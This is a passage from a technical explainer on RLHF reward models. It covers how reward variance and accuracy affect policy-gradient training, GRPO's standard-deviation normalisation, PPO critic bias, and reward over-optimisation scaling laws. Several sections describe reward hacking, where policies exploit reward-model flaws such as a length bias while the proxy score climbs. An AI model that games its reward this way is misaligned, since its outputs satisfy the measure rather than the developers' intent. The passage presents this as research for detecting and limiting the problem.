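| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

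Each reward was first rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 over a sample of 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, so each variance in the table is roughly a share of that reward's total variance. For the reward model trained only on on-policy pairs, about 63% of the variance is between responses to the same prompt, which is the part that a policy gradient can use. For ArmoRM, about 26% is between responses to the same prompt, and the rest is between prompts.

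Training used REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a policy gradient method without a critic. Its baseline for each response is the mean score of the other responses to the same prompt. Training with the shrunken ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. Some learned reward models also raised it faster at first than ArmoRM itself, even though ArmoRM defined the true reward.

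Razin and colleagues then correlated the properties of the six reward models with the gain in true reward after one epoch, which here covered half of the prompts. They repeated the analysis in three variations with a smaller policy, Pythia-1B:

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Average of variance and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | −0.507 | 0.940 |
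| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | −0.070 | 0.892 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback responses | 0.259 | 0.050 | −0.507 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.391 | 0.264 | −0.176 | 0.732 |

The correlation of 0.834 is the highest of four, each based on only six reward models. In the UltraFeedback variation, the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances, so variance could not explain much. The measure that combines variance with accuracy did best in every row, as one would expect if a reward has to both separate the responses and rank them correctly.

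The negative correlation for on-policy accuracy depends heavily on the shrunken ArmoRM. Variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained reward models in the first table in the same order, so that comparison can't show which of the two matters. The case against off-policy accuracy is stronger, because the reward model with the highest off-policy accuracy of the five had the lowest on-policy accuracy. Razin and colleagues found that such models guided training poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

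Accuracy matters more as training continues. In longer runs with a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner than with ArmoRM, and sometimes fell because of reward hacking. With accurate rewards, the policy also typically reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy. High reward variance speeds up early training, which matters a lot because developers usually stop after a few epochs.

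### How a mediocre response traps the policy

Low variance can also develop during training. In their 2026 follow-up paper, Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by how they affect the growth of the true reward. Underrating a mediocre response can be beneficial because it prevents the stalling described earlier. The arithmetic of their simulation shows how the stalling happens.

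In one version, the policy starts by giving 5% probability to the best response (reward 1), 50% to the mediocre one (0.8) and 15% to each of three bad ones (−1). The average reward is 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.45 = 0, so each response's advantage equals its reward. A response's logit grows at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so the best response's logit grows at 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, eight times as fast.

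Probabilities must sum to one, so a response gains probability only if its logit grows faster than the probability-weighted average across responses. That average is 0.135 here. The best response's logit grows more slowly than that, so the response loses probability at the start, despite having the largest advantage.

Suppose the policy later writes the mediocre response 99.9% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time. The best response's logit now grows at about 0.0002, 250 times slower than at the start, and the reward variance has fallen from 0.82 to 0.00004. The policy is now in the kind of flat region that the 2025 theorem describes. If the mediocre response had scored −1 from the beginning, the average reward would have started at −0.9, and only the best response would have had a positive advantage.

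This calculation treats the responses as unrelated, but a language model's responses share features, so raising the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others. Shang and colleagues showed that if the mediocre response resembles the best one, learning the mediocre response doesn't necessarily obstruct progress. If their features oppose each other, the delay grows and the policy may never reach the best response. Stalling on a clumsy but correct proof is therefore probably less harmful than stalling on a polite refusal to attempt one.

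### How much of this applies to GRPO?

GRPO standardises the scores within each group, which cancels any common factor and so removes some of the causes of slow learning. In principle, GRPO would learn as much from the shrunken ArmoRM as from the original, provided the small constant in the denominator is negligible. The slow learning in the Pythia experiment depended on using an algorithm that preserves the size of the gaps between scores.

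Standardisation can't help when good responses are so rare that the variance is low. Razin and colleagues used such a case to prove that different policies need different reward models. A reward model that gives a high reward only to one excellent response works well for a policy that sometimes writes that response, but is useless for a policy that almost never does. The same applies to a verifier. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight responses in a group will be wrong 92% of the time, and every advantage in that group will be zero.

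The mediocre trap combines both problems. When the policy writes the best response 0.1% of the time, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain it. In a group with one such response and seven mediocre ones, the best response has a standardised advantage of 2.65, whereas subtracting only the mean would give 0.175. GRPO therefore makes the signal about fifteen times larger when the best response appears, but does not make that response appear more often. Shang and colleagues' GRPO runs on pairs of constraints, described earlier, show that the policy can still get stuck.

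Standardisation also enlarges reward gaps that are only noise in the reward model. For GRPO, the reward model's on-policy accuracy (how well it orders the responses within a group) should therefore matter more than the raw variance of its rewards.

Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with four public reward models on three small policies, and the results give limited support to any simple rule. They sampled two responses per prompt, and for a pair the published formula gives advantages of +1 and −1 however large the gap between their rewards, so GRPO uses only the ranking. Yet when two reward models had the same on-policy accuracy of 70.0% on Pythia-1B, true reward rose by 0.131 with the lower-variance reward model and by 0.067 with the other.

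On a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, all four gains were between 0.274 and 0.290, which is within the variation between runs. The reward model with the highest variance, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the largest rise in its own score on all three policies but never the largest rise in the true reward. It also had the lowest on-policy accuracy of the four. Overall accuracy may be too coarse a measure even for GRPO, because it does not distinguish scattered mistakes from mistakes that follow a feature the policy can learn.

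### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

In an early study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train T5 models, a family of small language models from 2019, to write relevant, factual and complete answers to questions. For each reward model, they compared many versions saved at different points in its training. The result held for all three qualities and all three sizes of T5.

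However, the "highly accurate" reward models were at most 69% accurate for relevance, 77% for factuality and 70% for completeness. The independent reward models used to grade the finished policies were hardly better, at 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, so their errors could explain some of the paradox. Chen and colleagues also caution that they used one dataset and one reward-model architecture.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were correlated with worse results after training. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) then built a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. Across 113 reward models, scores on the new benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of the responses chosen in best-of-16 sampling on mathematics, coding and other tasks.

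The results were different with PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, the supervised version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
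| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

Very poor reward models made the policy worse, and the worst lowered its average score to 38.0. Nine reward models built on Tulu and trained on matching prompts scored about 50 or higher, and among these, greater accuracy brought no visible benefit. The policy averaged 60.2 with the lowest-scoring of the nine and 59.8 with the highest-scoring. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may hide differences that would appear if developers trained for longer or stopped at a worse checkpoint.

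The reward model with the highest benchmark score in the experiment, 72.9, barely improved the policy. It was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but was trained differently afterward. Lowering the KL penalty did not solve the problem, and other benchmarks showed the same pattern. Either low variance or low accuracy in the reward model's scores for the Tulu policy's own responses could explain the failure, and a benchmark made from many models' responses measures neither. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model and prompts instead of downloading the finished model.

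Shang and colleagues found that results depended more on the policy. They used RLOO to train four policies with each of 13 reward models, and they report similar observations with GRPO. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the top reward model on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, which scores 84.1, gave the second-smallest gain (0.238). RM-Gemma-2B, which scores 30.6, gave the second-largest (0.329).

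A 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model gave the largest gain of all 13 reward models when used to train OLMo-2-1B, but it lowered the true reward of two other policies. It lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's true reward by 1.945, while the other twelve reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs was 82.8%, in the middle of the range, and did not predict the drop.

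The choice of prompts for measuring accuracy also matters. Accuracy on the training prompts weakly predicted the policy's improvement, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 prompts, relabelled with ArmoRM's preferences, correlated negatively with it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that a benchmark built around individual users' preferences tracks the results of best-of-N sampling and PPO more closely than other benchmarks do.

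Shang and colleagues also tried to improve the measure with a "harm-aware" accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the overrated response still scores below the policy's average, since training will make that response less likely anyway. This measure usually predicted the best reward model better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the policy's improvement also stayed below 0.4. Giving more weight to responses that the policy is likely to write didn't consistently help. Shang and colleagues suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward for any measure based on them to do much better.

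## How do PPO's critic and GRPO's group comparison pass on errors in the reward?

A mistake in a score affects different tokens under the two algorithms. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts a response of 1,000 tokens, scoring it 1 instead of 0. GRPO raises the advantage of all 1,000 tokens equally. It also lowers the advantages of the other responses in the group, because the mistake raises the group's mean. In PPO, the error enters at the last token, and generalised advantage estimation multiplies it by $\lambda$ for each step back. At the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$, an error of 1 shrinks to 0.08 for a token 50 places before the end and to 0.006 at 100 places. Tokens earlier than that get their advantages almost entirely from the critic.

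### What the critic does with noise

PPO's critic learns from the rewards of every prompt, and it minimises its squared error by predicting the average reward. If the noise in the scores has a mean of zero, it tends to cancel across similar prompts and responses. GRPO's baseline averages only the scores of one group.

At $\lambda = 1$ this benefit of the critic is small. Even with a perfect critic, each advantage contains the noise in the response's own score, which has variance $\tau^2$. A baseline made from the seven other responses in a group of eight adds only $\tau^2/7$. The critic filters out much of the noise only when $\lambda$ is below 1 and its predictions replace part of the outcome.

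Systematic errors in the reward don't cancel out. If a reward model overrates bulleted lists by 1 point, a well-fitted critic learns to raise its prediction at the first bullet. PPO then credits that token, whereas GRPO spreads the same error over the whole response. A good critic can therefore make the policy learn a systematic flaw in the reward more efficiently.

### How a bad critic spoils a good reward

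The best-documented failures of PPO on long reasoning tasks happened with accurate rewards. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on contest mathematics. A rule-based verifier gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They initialized the critic from a reward model, as is common in RLHF. Accuracy fell from the start of training, and the responses became much shorter.

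The verifier's rewards did not favour short responses, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages and found a positive bias for early tokens. A reward model learns to score finished texts and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. When it is used as a critic, its predictions rise as the response gets longer, and each rise counts as a small success. If the prediction rises by 0.001 per token, at $\lambda = 0.95$ these rises add 0.02 to a typical token's advantage, whatever the answer. The bias was largest for the earliest tokens, so it favoured short responses.

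The critic's training made the problem worse because its targets also used $\lambda = 0.95$. For early tokens, these targets contained almost none of the final reward, so the critic learned mostly from its own later predictions. In Value-Calibrated PPO, Yuan and colleagues trained the critic on responses from the frozen initial policy before starting PPO. They also used $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's targets while keeping a lower value for the policy. On AIME, an American mathematics contest, accuracy was 5.6% with ordinary PPO, 35.8% with GRPO and 41.9% with Value-Calibrated PPO.

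Yuan and colleagues also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy was 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. They infer that the critic's regression tolerates noise better than the policy gradient does. They also argue that any critic can be paired with any $\lambda$ without adding bias, but their derivation removes only the baseline term. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the estimate still includes the critic's later predictions and any errors in them.

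Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, extended the method and removed its parts one at a time. These are some of the scores on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO, critic started from a reward model | 5% |
| VAPO without pretraining the critic | 11% |
| VAPO without separate $\lambda$ values for critic and policy | 33% |
| VAPO without adjusting $\lambda$ to response length | 45% |
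| Full VAPO | 60% |

The length adjustment sets the policy's $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(0.05\,l)$ for a response of $l$ tokens. A surprise affects roughly the $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens before it. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95, that is 20 tokens for a response of any length. With the adjustment, it is 5% of the length, or 500 tokens in a response of 10,000. For most tokens, the signal about whether the answer was right still comes through the critic, which helps explain why removing the critic's pretraining lowered the score by 49 points.

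An inaccurate critic can change the policy even when every response gets the same reward. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) ran PPO on four olympiad problems that their model never solved, so every response scored −0.5. A critic that always predicted −0.5 would have made every advantage zero, but the responses grew longer. They argue that the critic's last prediction is too high, so the final reward falls short of it, and that averaging the loss over tokens dilutes this negative error in longer responses.

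Fatemi and colleagues also warn against $\lambda = 1$. They bound how much changes in the critic's predictions can contribute to the average loss. At $\lambda = 1$ the bound grows in proportion to response length, while at 0.95 it stays at about 20 times the largest change from one token to the next. The bound is on the size of the loss, not the bias of the gradient, so the critic could still be a harmless baseline on average at $\lambda = 1$. It also treats every change in the prediction as an error, although even a perfect critic would change its prediction when the policy makes a mistake.

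### When the differences within a group are noise

GRPO has no critic to introduce errors, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes it sensitive to noise in the reward, because small differences in score can produce the same advantages as large ones. For example, scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

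Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as $r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the response's true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The group's variance is then about $\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, so

$$A_i \approx \frac{(f_i - \bar f) + (\varepsilon_i - \bar\varepsilon)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2}}, \qquad \text{share of } \text{Var}(A) \text{ due to quality} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2}$$

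The advantages have a variance of 1 whatever the mix of signal and noise in the reward. When $\tau^2$ is much larger than $\text{Var}(f)$, nearly all of that variance is noise, but the policy update is still full-sized.

Within one group, dividing by the standard deviation scales quality and noise by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. The harm comes from combining groups. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt, while the true qualities have a standard deviation of 1 on half of the prompts and 0.01 on the other half. If GRPO only subtracts the mean, the average noise variance in the advantages is 0.01 and the average quality variance is 0.50, a ratio of 1 to 50. If it also divides by each group's standard deviation, both averages are 0.50. The prompts with little variation in quality now contribute as much variance as the others, and 99% of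 that variance is noise.

Using more prompts can average out this noise if it is independent, but not if it follows a feature such as length. When all the responses are equally good, a reward model that adds a hundredth of a point to the longer ones pushes the policy towards length as strongly as a real difference in quality would. Advantages based only on the ranks of the scores have the same weakness, because the ranking of nearly tied scores is also mostly noise.

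Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight responses to each and scores from a learned reward model. Removing the division raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the win rate on creative-writing prompts from Arena-Hard, another benchmark, from 61.1% to 68.1%. The results were similar when they multiplied the reward by a measure of word-level variety. When they used a measure of variety in meaning instead, the AlpacaEval result improved but the Arena-Hard result didn't. On mathematics with a verifier, the division made little difference.

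This pattern fits the noise explanation, but the experiment didn't measure noise. Removing the division also changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, which could account for part of the gain.

Keeping the gaps at their original size can also let other terms in the objective outweigh the reward on prompts with low reward variance. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this in language models that act over several turns. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the reward gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient of the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. On low-variance prompts the other terms dominated, and the models drifted towards reasoning that looked varied but hardly depended on the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the reward gradient on such prompts but also enlarges the noise.

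They address this by updating only on the prompts with the highest reward variance, which improved results on planning, mathematics, web navigation and code. But the filter can't separate quality from noise, because it measures their combined variance, $\text{Var}(f) + \tau^2$. It works best where the noise is about equally large on every prompt.

### When the size of the reward carries information

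GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can distort even an error-free reward. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, trained a language model to search the news and give probabilities for future events. The reward was the negative of the Brier score, which is the sum of squared differences between the stated probabilities and the outcome. This reward is "proper", meaning that a forecaster maximises it on average by stating its true belief.

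Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a policy's forecasts all lie close to 70%. Raising a forecast by one percentage point improves the score by about 0.012 if the event happens and worsens it by about 0.028 if it doesn't. Since 0.7 × 0.012 equals 0.3 × 0.028, the two effects cancel on average and don't move the policy. But GRPO divides the score differences within a group by their standard deviation. All the forecasts in a group share one outcome, so the standard deviation is small when the event happens and large when it doesn't, and dividing by it makes the upward and downward pushes equally strong. The policy then moves towards certainty because the upward push comes 70% of the time.

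Ye and colleagues prove a more general result for events with several outcomes. With very large groups, the policy learns as if the true probabilities of the outcomes were each divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, then rescaled to sum to one. Depending on those standard deviations, the forecasts may become too confident, too cautious or biased towards the wrong outcome.

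In their experiments with the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air, dividing made the forecasts overconfident. Both the Brier score and the logarithmic score got steadily worse during training, whichever of them served as the reward. But how often the outcome forecast as most likely was right didn't change significantly, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

Fractional rewards raise a related problem. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend films, books and music, using Reddit requests that several people had answered. The existing method, Rank-GRPO, scored each list of recommendations against one person's reply at a time. On the film data, the choice of reply accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages.

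Averaging the reward over all the replies removes that noise but makes the rewards fractional. Suppose one list in a group of eight includes a film that one of 40 people suggested, and the other lists score nothing. The rewards are 1/40 and seven zeros, and the list with the film gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had suggested the film. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation of a mixed group of eight always lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it can't change the relative weight of two groups by a factor of more than 1.51.

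One run with averaged rewards diverged, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47. But another run, on a different model and with a control on list length, trained normally, so the fortyfold amplification is a worst case. Li, Jiang and colleagues settled on a reward of 1 for any title that at least one person had suggested. With this reward, training took 25% to 53% as many steps to match the score the baseline reached after 2,000 steps.

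### Right-or-wrong rewards and unanimous groups

With rewards of 0 and 1, the effect of the division has an exact form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when $k$ of $G$ responses are correct, the update for that prompt, before clipping and the KL term, is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

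Here $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for the correct and the wrong responses, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Without the division, the factor is $\sigma^2$. The division therefore changes how much each prompt counts but not the expected direction of its update. In a group of eight, the factors are:

| Correct responses | With division ($\sigma$) | Without division ($\sigma^2$) |
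|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, a group of eight with one correct response counts for 66% as much as an evenly split group, compared with 44% without the division. The division helps the policy learn from rare successes, but it also gives more weight to the groups in which a single wrong verdict does the most damage.

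A group contributes nothing to GRPO's update if its answers are all correct or all wrong. This happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous in this way. To get 95% of the average update that a very large group would give, a group needs 11 answers if the policy solves the problem half the time, and 69 if it solves it 5% of the time.

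GRPO is protected from noise when every response in a group gets the same score, because the group then produces no update. If eight responses are equally good, a correct verifier scores them identically and the policy doesn't change. A reward model almost never gives exact ties, so the same eight responses get slightly different scores, and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores turns those small differences into a full-sized update. This is one reason GRPO suits verifiers, though it comes from the division rather than from the comparison within a group.

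The KL penalty still applies when all the responses in a group get the same reward, and it can be harmful when every group is like this. Fatemi and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on four problems that it couldn't solve. The advantages were all zero, and the responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short responses have a smaller KL penalty.

### What Dr. GRPO and DAPO change

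In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It removes the division by the standard deviation because, they argue, this gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard. The result is the leave-one-out method RLOO, up to a constant factor, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The Pythia experiments on reward variance used RLOO, so their findings about gap sizes apply more directly to Dr. GRPO than to GRPO.

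Dr. GRPO also removes the division by response length. In the original objective, each token of a wrong 2,000-token response gets half the penalty of a token in a wrong 1,000-token response, so a policy that fails can reduce its penalty by writing more. Liu and colleagues found that removing the division stopped wrong responses from growing longer and longer. They also found the same division in several popular PPO implementations. Fatemi and colleagues object that the effect of length is less simple, because a longer response also has more terms in the sum. However, their analysis also concludes that negative advantages encourage longer responses.

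DAPO, a variant of GRPO for large-scale training, keeps the division by the standard deviation and changes what goes into the batch. *Writing-Zero* (2025) lists four changes in DAPO: a higher upper limit for clipping, equal weight for every token, a modified reward for overlong responses, and "dynamic sampling". Dynamic sampling discards every group in which all or none of the responses are correct and draws new prompts until the batch is full. According to *DAPO* (2025), the share of prompts that the policy always solves grows during training. Without the filter, fewer groups would therefore contribute to the gradient as training continued, and it would become noisier.

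The filter also discards most groups from the hardest prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises the filter for concentrating training on medium-difficulty problems and proposes sampling more responses to the hard ones instead.

Dynamic sampling can also concentrate a verifier's errors. If the policy never solves a certain problem, a correct verifier rejects every response, and DAPO discards the group because all its rewards are the same. But if the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of responses, 7.7% of groups of eight will contain at least one false success and pass the filter. Each of these groups trains the policy toward a wrong answer. How much this harms the whole run depends on the verifier's combined rates of false positives and false negatives.

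DAPO's filter helps little with a learned reward model, because it removes only groups whose rewards are exactly tied. Requiring a minimum reward variance, as in *RAGEN-2*, can also remove groups whose rewards are nearly tied.

### Are small-group baselines biased?

Discarding unanimous groups also biases the advantage estimates. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that, in the remaining groups, the mean-centred advantage is on average too low for prompts the policy usually fails and too high for prompts it usually solves.

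If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time and writes eight responses per group, all eight fail in 43% of groups. The remaining groups each contain at least one success, so their average success rate is 17.6% and their baseline is too high. A correct response gets an average advantage of 0.79, where the true success rate would give 0.90. Larger groups reduce the error. Yang and colleagues prove that dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the error for very hard or very easy prompts.

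This bias is less serious than it sounds. Yang and colleagues note that the advantage is unbiased over all groups, including the unanimous ones. Unanimous groups add nothing to the gradient, so leaving them out can't change its expected direction for a prompt. It only divides the expected size by the probability of a mixed group. In the example, each remaining group gives an update about 1.8 times the average over all groups, so a filter that refills the batch gives a hard prompt more weight per group kept.

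Yang and colleagues correct the advantages by tracking the policy's recent success rate and giving more weight to hard prompts. This improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The gain may come as much from the extra weight on hard prompts as from removing a bias.

### When does dividing by the standard deviation help?

Dividing by the group's standard deviation helps when rewards are reliable but their scale varies arbitrarily between prompts, as with the ArmoRM scores that Razin and colleagues shrank on half of the prompts. It also helps with an accurate verifier when the developer wants the model to learn more from hard problems. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick with 6,000 artificial prompts and no language model, GRPO raised success on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, stalled on them.

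Dividing by the group's standard deviation does harm when the differences within a group are smaller than the noise in the scores, or when the size of the reward is part of the task, as with probability forecasts. A developer can then skip the division or divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Dividing by one number for the batch controls the overall scale and preserves the relative sizes of the prompts' rewards. The choice still needs testing, because the harmful cases may not be typical. In the recommender experiments, averaged rewards kept improving with a batch-wide scale, but the 2-billion-parameter model did better with GRPO's group scale.

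## What happens when a flawed preference model is optimised for a long time?

A reward model can help early in training and do harm later, because training changes the responses it scores. Its test accuracy is measured only on the responses in the test set. After a few hundred updates, the policy may produce quite different responses, having shifted towards them because the reward model scores them highly.

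### How errors enter a preference model and grow

Some errors come from the people who supply the comparisons. If labellers were equally likely to disagree on every comparison, the 72.6% agreement rate among InstructGPT's labellers would mean that about 16% of labels, or one in six, recorded a minority view. Bradley–Terry training allows for such disagreement and uses it to set the gaps between scores.

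Careless mistakes distort those gaps. If labellers flip a share $\varepsilon$ of their labels at random, a response that people prefer with probability $P$ wins in the data with probability $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$. With 10% of labels flipped, a 90% preference appears as 82%, and the implied gap shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.5. A 99% preference appears as 89%, and its gap shrinks from 4.6 points to 2.1. The better response still scores higher, but the gaps for strong preferences shrink by a larger proportion than those for mild ones, so no change in $\beta$ can fully restore them all.

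Labelling mistakes with a common cause are more harmful than random ones. If tired labellers tend to pick the longer answer, the reward model learns that length is a sign of quality. It can also learn this from correct labels, because when longer answers in the training data really are better, the comparisons don't show where the benefit ends.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty shows how training magnifies a small bias of this kind. Suppose the lengths of the reference model's answers are normally distributed with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, and the reward model adds an undeserved 0.1 point for every extra 100 words. This bias raises the predicted probability that people prefer the longer of two equally good answers, 100 words apart, from 50% to 52.5%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy's answers average 400 words. At $\beta = 0.02$, they average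 800 words, longer than almost anything the reference model writes. If the reward model was trained on the reference model's answers, its scores at that length are extrapolations.

### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring this process with people would require new human judgments at every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. The OpenAI researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's responses.

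The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score fitted one curve for PPO and another for best-of-$n$ sampling:

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{o}} \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta_{\text{o}}' d)$$

The coefficients $\beta_{\text{o}}$ and $\beta_{\text{o}}'$ measure over-optimisation and are unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. The square root is a natural scale because, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to training time.

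The PPO curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta_{\text{o}} - 1}$, and the gain there is $\beta_{\text{o}} d^*$. The gain falls back to zero at $e$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. A developer who watches only the proxy score cannot tell when training reaches either point.

Larger reward models had almost the same $\alpha$ but a smaller $\beta_{\text{o}}$. This difference has a large effect because $\beta_{\text{o}}$ appears in the exponent. If it falls from one third of $\alpha$ to one quarter, the peak moves 2.7 times further out and the gain at the peak doubles. More preference data also helped, though it affected the coefficients less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed close to chance. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score over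 one pass, but four times as much data improved it substantially.

Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't exploit the proxy faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less.

Gao and colleagues also considered whether noise could explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $Z$, then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

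$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

extra points of gold score. With equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. They therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the proxy's training data, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do.

The experiment probably leaves out part of the problem, because the gold model has its own errors and a policy trained on real human labels can also exploit the difference between what labellers choose and what they want. All the models came from the GPT-3 family, and the PPO settings were mostly defaults.

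### What later work confirmed and changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO curve also fitted methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but didn't stop over-optimisation, so length was only one of the features being exploited.

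Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating training as a choice among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

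where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit holds because moving a distribution by $K$ raises the average of a normal variable by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The second holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and nothing is known about the rest. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data. Once data is the limit, doubling the largest possible gain takes about the fourth power of the number of comparisons, for example a trillion instead of a thousand.

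To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could reach grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$. This form explained 97% to 99% of the variation, far more than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, growth with $\log M$ fitted about equally well.

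They also added noise to the preference labels by drawing each winner at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, rather than always choosing the higher-scoring response. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The same pattern held, with 95% to 96% of the variation explained, so more data can still improve the result even when a third of the labels are "wrong".

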